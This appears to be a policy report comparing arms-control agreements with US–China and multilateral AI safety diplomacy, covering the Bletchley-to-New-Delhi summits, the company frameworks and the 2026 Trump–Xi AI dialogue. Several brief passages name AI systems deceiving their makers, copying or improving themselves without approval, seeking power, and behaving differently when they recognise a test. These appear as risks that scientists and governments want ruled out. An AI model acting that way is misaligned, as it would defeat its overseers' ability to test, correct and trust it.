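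### American and Chinese nuclear experts

Evangelista is cautious about applying this history to China. The scientists' meetings were special because private Americans and Soviets rarely had contact, whereas Americans and Chinese meet often. He also asks whether Chinese scientists can reach their leaders, and whether those leaders would overrule the security services to follow the scientists' advice.

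The American academy's committee began meeting Chinese weapons scientists in 1988. In 2008 the two groups published a glossary of nuclear terms in English and Chinese. It is a modest product, but it lets each government check translations in advance rather than argue about them during a crisis.

In the mid-1990s the American weapons laboratories also started direct exchanges with their Chinese counterparts. In July 1998 they demonstrated in Beijing how to guard and account for nuclear material. The next year a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The exchanges ended, although several American experts disputed parts of the Cox Report. Even if the committee was right about the spying, the lessons on protecting nuclear material had not necessarily helped the spies. Official cooperation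 on protecting nuclear material later revived, and a joint training center opened in Beijing in 2016.

From 2004 American and Chinese officials also attended yearly nuclear talks in a private capacity, alongside scholars and retired officers. The American government paid for much of this Track 1.5 dialogue and let it lapse in 2019, apparently because China had never agreed to turn it into official talks. Reuters reported that when a smaller group met in Shanghai in March 2024, Chinese participants told the Americans that China would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan because it could win without them. An official might have been unable to discuss such a war at all. The Americans could not treat the remark as a promise, but they learned what some well-connected Chinese experts believed, or wanted Washington to believe.

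### Talks about AI

Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general who then headed Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it at first. Participants have discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how much human control such weapons need. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, has taken part for seven years in a Track II dialogue on these subjects, probably this one. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he discusses concerns that the United States and China share about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. From the start of the dialogue until this May, when Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one, the two governments held only one official meeting devoted to AI, in May 2024.

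The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), organized by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum, mainly bring together scientists. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist. Yao signed the first three statements and Hinton the second and third, according to the participant list *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Both attended the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

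| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should register the most capable AI models, and developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. |
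| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies, developers should show that their systems are safe, and scientists should study verification. |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give safety assurances, governments should agree on limits that others can check, and funders should support research on AI that is safe by design. |

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents these meetings as a successor to Pugwash, and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms treaties. The meetings most resemble the early Pugwash, when eminent scientists issued warnings together. The statements are useful because they show that leading Chinese and Western scientists agree on what to fear. But while the seismologists of 1986 could offer their governments a working instrument, a government that accepted the Beijing list would still need a test for whether an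 AI system was seeking power, and a way to confirm that the other country was running it.

Private researchers could do more of that kind of work now. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges at a Brookings discussion in October 2026. The exchanges would cover how to test AI systems that may behave differently when they recognize a test, and how to build secure environments to contain them. They could begin before either government accepted limits. Officials in both countries may still worry, as the Soviet military did, that visiting researchers will learn too much.

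The newest talks between China and the United States have stayed closer to their governments. On August 25, 2026, about 40 people met in Beijing for a Track 1.5 dialogue that the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American organization, have run since 2023. The theme was "constructive strategic stability" (Feng, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, 2026), the phrase the two governments now use for their relationship. Xinhua's *China, US hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports that participants called for more cooperation on AI, trade, healthcare and food security, and spoke of carrying out what the two presidents had already agreed. Such a meeting can build support for a summit's results, but it is less likely to produce ideas new to both leaders.

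### Has any AI proposal reached a leaders' text?

The best candidate for a summit result shaped by unofficial talks is the statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts had discussed the idea in such talks for years. But it had been official American policy since 2022, so the US government did not need private experts to suggest it. The talks may have made the idea familiar in Beijing before Xi accepted it, though neither government has published anything that shows this.

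The evidence that the scientists' other proposals influenced governments is weaker. In May 2024, two months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, ministers at an AI summit in Seoul included deception and self-copying by AI systems in a list of severe risks. Some AI companies had already published similar lists, and China did not sign the ministers' statement. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles the emergency preparations that scientists requested in Venice. But governments have set up hotlines since 1963, and the United States and China both had new reasons to want one for AI.

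Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October discussion that official talks matter because they need a "green light from the top in China". Xi wrote Yao a public letter of praise in June 2024, but it was about teaching and research. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether Yao or another participant can influence Xi on AI. Von Hippel (2013) recalls a similar uncertainty in 1983 and 1984, when he and his American colleagues did not know that Velikhov was one of Gorbachev's advisers.

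## Why were some agreements kept and others not?

The promises covered so far compare as follows, with the best-kept ones first.

| Promise | Visible from outside? | Who was responsible | What ended it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987: destroy intermediate-range missiles | Partly | Inspection agencies | American withdrawal in 2019, after accusing Russia of a breach | 3 |
| Test protocol, 1990: measure large underground tests | Partly | Measurement teams | Both countries stopped testing | 3 |
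| START I, 1991: cut long-range forces | Partly | Inspection agencies | Expired in 2009 | 3 |
| Kazakhstan, 1995: dismantle a biological weapons plant | No | Kazakh and American crews | Completed | 3 |
| Global Partnership, 2002: destroy Russia's chemical weapons | No | Russian plants, donors and OPCW inspectors | Completed in 2017 | 3 for the declared stock |
| Syria, 2013: give up chemical weapons | No | OPCW inspectors | Declared stock removed in 2014 | 3 for the declared stock |
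| New START, 2010: cut long-range forces further | Partly | Inspection agencies | Russian suspension in 2023, expiry in 2026 | 3, then about 2 |
| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–16: clear out bomb material | Partly | Each leader's government | Leaders stopped meeting | 3 for clearances, 2 overall |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972: cap launchers and defenses | Yes | Military commands | SALT I lapsed in 1977, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 | 2 |
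| Launch notices, 1988 | Yes | Duty officers | Still running | 2 |
| Parallel announcements, 1991–92: withdraw short-range weapons | Partly | Each military | Russia disowned them in 2004 | 2 |
| Obama and Xi, 2015: no commercial hacking | Rarely | Ministers, but not China's army | Probably the trade conflict from 2017 | 2, then 0 |
| Biden and Putin, 2021: act on ransomware | Yes | Russia's security service | Invasion of Ukraine | 2, for a few weeks |
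| Trilateral visits, 1992: open Russian biological sites | No | Officers from the old Soviet programs | Russian military's refusal | 2 for civilian sites, 0 for military ones |
| Biden and Xi, 2023: restore military contacts | Partly | Military commands | Still running | 1 or 2 |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Duty officers | Still running | 1 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Nobody | In force, though the Soviet Union broke it | 1 |
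| Singapore, 2018: denuclearize Korea | Partly | Officials without authority | Talks collapsed in 2019 | 1 |
| Detargeting, 1994 and 1998 | No | Missile crews | Nothing known | 0 |
| Early-warning center, 2000 | Yes | Nobody in particular | Never opened | 0 |
| Five leaders, 2022: nuclear war must never be fought | Nothing to see | Nobody | Nothing to end | 0 |

Part of this pattern comes from the scale itself, because a promise cannot score 3 unless the parties agreed on a way to check it. How the promises ended is more informative. The INF Treaty is the only inspected agreement in the table that collapsed over an accusation of cheating, and its inspections had ended 13 years before the United States made that accusation in 2014. New START and the ransomware talks broke down largely because of the war in Ukraine, which was unrelated to whether anyone could check compliance. An explanation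 therefore has to cover both why governments sometimes let inspectors in and why those arrangements do or don't last.

### Inspectors can help an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the best-developed explanation of why governments refuse inspectors. When two rivals both build weapons, often neither gains much advantage and both end up poorer, so both would benefit from a deal to build less. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they don't make one, because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse because inspectors would also learn things that could help an attacker.

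Their model has two states, which one can call the builder and the watcher:

1. The builder can arm in secret. The watcher can offer terms on whatever the two are disputing, or it can take a costly step such as an attack, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own.
2. Without a deal, the builder arms, because new weapons would force the watcher to offer better terms. The watcher either puts up with this or takes the costly step.
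3. Under a deal, the watcher offers better terms for as long as it sees no arming. The builder can stay closed, leaving the watcher to rely on spies and satellites, or it can admit inspectors, who are more likely to catch it.
4. The builder keeps the deal if what it risks losing is worth more than what it could gain by cheating.
5. Inspectors may also reveal the builder's weak points. If they reveal too much, the watcher does better by breaking the deal and attacking.

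The fourth step is an inequality, slightly simplified here:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for honesty, G is what the builder gains from having the new weapons, k is the cost of trying, and δ is a discount on future benefits. Suppose, with made-up numbers and no discount, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10 percent. The watcher then has to catch at least one attempt in three. If λ is 20 percent, it has to catch seven in eight, which might mean putting inspectors inside military bases.

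A deal with inspectors is therefore possible only if some level of openness is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the builder. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. It does not arise if satellites alone catch enough cheating. In their model, if inspectors learned nothing useful to an attacker, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspection could then be perfect, so the watcher would see cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal, and both states would save money until then.

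Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence is from Iraq. UN inspectors wanted access to the Special Security Office, which had hidden Iraq's weapons programs but also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction of inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

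The treaties that limited large warships in 1922 and 1930 worked without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in plain view. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have shown France how little Britain had to defend France with.

The INF Treaty also allowed inspection while protecting secrets. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American plants that held secret technology. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring at only one factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

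New START fits the model only in part. When Putin suspended the treaty in 2023, he complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack the bases that Americans wanted to inspect, which is the danger the model describes. But his later offer to keep the treaty's limits did not involve inspections, so that danger cannot explain why Trump turned it down.

Skeptics of arms control think the emphasis on inspection is misplaced. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that hostile governments will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The Soviet biological program supports this view, but the INF Treaty does not, because Moscow scrapped missiles that it had refused to give up in 1983. Skeptics could reply that Gorbachev was no longer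 hostile. That may be true, but nobody could be sure of it in 1987, so the inspections were useful.

### When weapons look like ordinary goods

Inspection is harder for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, look at two qualities. One is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies and split some of them into periods, because their qualities changed over time. This produced 29 cases:

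| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for control. | 16 cases, including warships and tanks. Control is possible with limited inspections or none. |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | 6 cases, including nuclear material. Control is possible with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". |

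They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections would expose sensitive information.

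The two papers give different reasons why the United States and the Soviet Union could limit missiles in 1972 after failing to agree on a freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in Soviet missiles, which in the early 1960s used the same boosters and launch sites as space rockets. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Both changes probably helped, but one case is not enough to tell which mattered more.

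Kazakhstan opened its part of the Soviet biological weapons program, while Russia kept its military laboratories closed. This difference is hard to explain by technology, because both countries inherited parts of the same program.

The 2015 hacking promise is also only an apparent exception. It worked for about two years in the middle of the dead zone, but Obama and Xi limited one use of hacking and left both countries' tools alone. Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting uses rather than tools for technologies in the dead zone, where they expect AI to belong. Under this approach, however, a government learns of a violation only after the damage is done.

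Their ratings deserve some caution because the same two researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes, and they already knew which agreements had failed. In several cases, such as airships, the winners of a war imposed the limits on the losers, so these cases show little about voluntary agreements.

### Opponents and owners at home

A leader who negotiates abroad also has to satisfy people at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as playing at two tables at once, and calls the set of deals a leader could get approved at home a "win-set". Two leaders can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap. A leader with a small win-set can bargain harder by pointing out that a legislature will reject anything weaker, but is also more likely to bring home a deal that fails.

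START II fits this well, because Yeltsin signed it and the Russian parliament then put off ratifying it for years.

Foreign pressure can also help one side of a domestic argument. Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped it win. Something similar may have happened in China in 2015, when the American demand for less commercial hacking suited Xi's campaign to control the army.

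Some promises failed even though they needed no legislature's consent, so ratification cannot explain those failures. Whether some office at home wants the promise kept matters more in these cases. Duty officers send launch notices as part of their daily work, but no command needed the early-warning center, and Yeltsin left biological disarmament to officers from the old Soviet programs.

A change of leader can lead to broken promises, but does not always. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, and the Trump administration replaced the dialogue that Obama and Xi had set up. START I, however, ran its full 15 years even though the Soviet Union, one of its two signatories, dissolved within five months of signing it.

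Upheaval may even help governments reach agreements. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that a government certain its rival will cheat signs nothing, while one certain its rival will behave needs no formal agreement. Political turmoil in the rival country makes either government less sure. A government that was 90 percent certain of being cheated and now thinks the odds are even would find a deal with strict inspections worth the risk. At a meeting with Reagan in Miami in September 1987, his advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate and how much verification to demand. Three months later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which had unusually strict inspections.

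The parallel announcements of 1991 fit Vaynman's argument less well. They came at the height of the Soviet collapse, when uncertainty was greatest, and included no checks. Her argument is about formal agreements, so it may not cover these pledges, but they led to the largest cuts in the table. It is also better at explaining why governments sign agreements than why they keep them.

### Does it matter whether leaders get along?

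Many scholars of international relations have dismissed what leaders tell each other, because leaders have reasons to lie. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues instead that people read each other's intentions better in person, which makes cooperation more likely. Holmes and Wheeler (2019), in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, ask why some leaders bond and others do not. Drawing on sociology and studies of speed dating, they propose four conditions for bonding: the leaders are physically together, outsiders are kept away, both leaders focus on the same thing, and they share a mood.

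Holmes and Wheeler's example of a good bond is Reagan and Gorbachev, who met at four summits between 1985 and 1988. Their opposite example is Vienna in 1961, where Kennedy felt that Khrushchev had beaten him badly. They think this contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, which would mean that a meeting can do harm. Their paper offers a theory but does not test it. Testing it is difficult mainly because observers usually decide whether two leaders bonded after seeing how things turned out. Trump and Kim fit the theory poorly, since both spoke warmly of their relationship while North Korea kept producing bomb material.

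*Summit Meetings* (Druckman and Wallensteen, 2017) lists just over 100 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014. Druckman and Wallensteen compared the number of meetings each year with the number of armed conflicts involving either country in the year before, the same year and the year after. After the Cold War, the leaders met more often when either country was involved in more armed conflicts, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.80, and the level of conflict was about the same before and after the meetings. They conclude that wars lead to summits but summits do not reduce wars.

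This is weak evidence about weapons. They count a ten-minute conversation between Obama and Putin the same as two days at Reykjavik. Both summits and conflicts became more common after 1990, so part of the correlation may reflect the period. They did not test whether summits lead to arms treaties, which they list as a question for future research. Judging by their figures, the number of meetings seems to matter little. George W. Bush had 29 with Russian leaders, and the one arms treaty he and Putin signed, in 2002, had no inspections of its own. Reagan had five with Gorbachev, which produced the INF Treaty.

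In *The Political and Economic Consequences of the Summit Diplomatic Activity*, Simon (2012) studied over 2,000 summits that American presidents attended after the Second World War. She found that they had a small positive effect on relations with the other country, and that the effect was stronger during the Cold War. Most of these summits were with friendly governments, so her result may not apply to rivals.

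### What so few cases can prove

Comparisons of summits are unreliable because leaders choose when to meet. They often meet when officials have a text ready to sign, which makes summits look more productive than they are. But they also meet for reasons that have little to do with results. *Cold War Tango*, a study of when American and Soviet leaders sought summits, found that time in office and job security mattered more than strategic or economic concerns. Malis and Smith (2020) found that a face-to-face meeting with an American president greatly reduces a foreign leader's risk of losing power. A leader who wants the political benefit of a meeting may make a promise there and later lose interest in it.

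Most meetings between leaders are not about weapons. Heads of state and government have made about 2,734 foreign trips a year since 2010, according to the University of Denver's *We tracked every overseas trip*, while Vaynman lists 225 arms control agreements over three centuries.

The 21 promises in the table are too few to distinguish between four explanations, and they are not independent. The INF inspections were the model for START I's, and New START continued much of the same system, so these three successes are closer to a single success. The table also leaves out ideas that governments dropped before any leader heard of them. The United States had a part in all 21 promises, and the Soviet Union or Russia in most. Only three involved a promise between the United States and China alone (the 1998 part of the detargeting pledges, the 2015 hacking deal and the 2023 military contacts),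 and none of these included inspections.

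## What have leaders' meetings on AI produced so far?

None of the 21 promises compared above concerns AI, because leaders began making promises about it only in November 2023. Since then their meetings have led to government institutes that test AI models, an international scientific report and a series of declarations. In September 2026 Trump and Xi added a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. No government has agreed to let another inspect its work on AI, so none of these results scores a 3.

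### The summits that began at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. It was hardly a summit in the strict sense, since most governments sent ministers instead of their leaders. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris, and China sent a vice minister of science and technology, although some members of Sunak's party had wanted him to leave China out. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental.

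Three more meetings followed, and each host gave the series a new name and a broader subject.

| Meeting | Who signed the main text | What followed on safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Testing institutes and a scientific report | 1, but 2 for Britain |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China | A network of institutes, and promises from 16 companies | 1 |
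| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Nothing that outsiders can check | 0 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organizations, including the United States and China | Voluntary collections of tools and case studies | 0 |

In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and he warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that it contained too little about national security and too little practical detail on global governance.

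The United States did sign the declaration in New Delhi a year later. But Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told that meeting that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could do both because the declaration was voluntary.

The Seoul text had the fewest signatures and led to the most work. As with the gift baskets at the Nuclear Security Summits, a small group could promise more because it did not have to weaken the text to satisfy a reluctant country. But here the reluctant country was China, which has the most capable AI companies outside the United States.

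### Institutes, a report and company promises

Britain had set up a government taskforce on advanced AI months before Bletchley and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in time for the meeting. Harris announced an American institute during her visit. On the second day of the meeting, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

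Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not given the British institute access to models before release. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. The companies also described the tests in their own reports, which is why Britain scores a 2. The summit helped by giving an existing British project a deadline and an audience of company heads. But the institutes still depend on the companies' goodwill, and no company promised to hold back a model if an institute objected to it.

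The leaders in Seoul promised to connect such institutes. Nine countries and the EU formed a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has run several joint model-testing exercises, so it scores a 1. Its founders soon changed their emphasis. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In one of its best-known reports that year, the American center judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to be less capable and less secure than American ones. Several Chinese institutions formed a counterpart in early 2025, but it did not join the network or work with the American center, even though the two countries had the strongest AI companies.

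The International AI Safety Report has kept China involved more successfully. The Bletchley governments asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and about 30 countries, including China, named experts to advise him. An interim version appeared before the Seoul meeting, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Anyone can read the reports and check their references, so nobody disputes that this promise was kept. It scores a 1 because it summarizes research without asking governments to act on it. The United States backed the first full report but declined to back the second.

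Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each promised that before the Paris meeting it would publish a framework describing which risks it considered intolerable, how it would test for them, and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. In an extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model.

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul meeting, but the deadline seems to have prompted others to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris meeting approached, though xAI's text was only a draft. The eight that had not published one included all three Chinese signatories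 (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) as well as IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral.

Following a safety framework is much harder for companies than publishing one. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a report on its safety tests only weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

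The scale was designed for states, but it can be applied loosely to companies. The 12 published frameworks deserve a 2, because anyone can see that the companies published them as promised. Outsiders mostly have to trust the companies about what they then do inside their laboratories.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese leaders have also dealt with AI in their own meetings.

| Meeting | What the leaders promised | What happened by December 5, 2026 | Score |
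|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks on AI | One meeting of officials, in Geneva | 1 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing that outsiders can see | 0 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New talks on AI safety | One session, during trade talks in September | 1 |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue, with an exchange in November | Neither government had announced the exchange | 0 |
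| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Neither government had announced its opening | 0 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans will take part in major military decisions, by the American account only | No confirmation in the Chinese account | 0 |

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. Newspapers had predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, but the two governments announced only that they would hold talks about the risks of advanced AI. They gave no date for the talks, and officials first met six months later.

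The two governments held only one such meeting, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Technology specialists from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese one. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their access to AI technology, which the Americans had said beforehand they would not negotiate. The governments published separate summaries and no joint result. The Woodside promise scores a 1 because the governments created a channel and used it once.

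Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included the statement about nuclear weapons in their summaries of the meeting, in nearly the same words.

The summit probably deserves some credit for China's promise. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. China did so only when its president met the American president. But the promise is as hard to check as the pledges not to aim missiles, because it concerns procedures inside secret command systems. It is also narrow, since an AI system could still analyze the radar data that persuades a president to launch, as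 long as a human gives the order.

Trump and Xi did not revive the dialogue at their first meeting of Trump's second term, in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The Chinese summary of the meeting only listed AI among several subjects on which the two countries could cooperate.

### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials argued in July that the talks would help Washington by revealing China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That is a sensible argument to make to skeptical Americans, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little in the talks, much as governments refuse inspectors who might learn too much.

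For months, neither China nor the United States announced a date for the talks. On September 7, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether they would happen within weeks. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that the two countries were in contact about AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

The talks took place less than two weeks later, during trade negotiations in New York just before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, terms diplomats use for most meetings. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that officials discussed sharing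 information about AI risks and warning each other early. The Beijing promise therefore scores a 1, but only on the basis of a single session during talks that were mainly about tariffs.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel in New York, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents therefore approved in Washington something that their officials had negotiated a few days earlier. Xi's state visit ran from September 23 to 25. The White House published its fact sheet shortly before midnight on the last day, and the Chinese government published its own text on September 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and their passages on AI compare as follows:

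| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

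The two texts are so similar that officials from both countries must have agreed on most of the wording. The clearest difference is the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence". Berkowitz reported that the White House said the two countries had agreed to use his term. Neither the Chinese text nor *Urgent* (2026), the first announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, uses it. China may have agreed that Americans could use the term in their own documents, or the White House may have overstated the agreement.

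The word "superintelligence" in the American text is probably harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general. But researchers normally use it for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything. If a later administration read the text that way, it could argue that the channel covers very few incidents. In 1991 and 1992, the American and Russian governments promised to move warheads to "central storage" but turned out to mean different places.

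Neither text defines an incident or specifies who would report one or how quickly. A person involved in the talks on the Chinese side said that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to work on the specifics in November, according to *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

Political support for the agreement was uneven. According to the news report that quotes the two texts, both governments had at first responded critically when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. Trump called fears of AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, and Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to keep America ahead. During the September visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American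 leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

China welcomed the dialogue, but when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked on September 28 whether it would be enough to govern AI worldwide, he said that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

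### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

On November 10, nine days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected them to compete hard. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's summary of the September agreement mentioned neither testing nor human authority.

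Trump and Xi met on November 19, the same day as their three-way meeting with Putin. The declaration from the three-way meeting repeated the old sentence about nuclear war but has no point on AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

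The Chinese account does not support him. The only sentence on AI in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It attributes this to Xi, not to both presidents, and does not mention weapons or armed forces. The lack of any agreement on AI is significant because the account does report one on another subject, saying that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The account also leaves out the AI dialogue and the incident channel.

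The difference has at least three possible explanations. Xi may have accepted the military point in conversation but not wanted it in writing. Chinese officials may have left it out of a short summary devoted mostly to Xi's own remarks. Or Bessent may have applied Xi's general sentence about human control to the military. The third seems the most likely, because the Chinese government does not object in principle to publishing such promises. When Xi accepted the nuclear promise in Lima, it published it at once.

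Bessent also described the agreement in two ways during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, which would cover a drone choosing its target. He then said that no "major" military operation should start without a human, which would let drones choose targets in a war that a human had started. American policy on autonomous weapons has for years required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than his first version. The Treasury does not write rules for the armed forces, so an order from the Pentagon or the Chinese military would be much better evidence of an agreement than his interview.

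The claimed agreement and the Lima promise both score 0, but the Lima promise is stronger because each government can at least quote the other's text back to it.

Trump also rejected global rules for AI while in Shenzhen, as Kratsios had in New Delhi. Xi had called for more cooperation on AI in a speech to business leaders that week, according to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an essay by the legal scholar Abiri (2026) in the Chinese business publication Caixin. Trump was willing to accept a line of communication with Beijing but not rules that other countries would help write.

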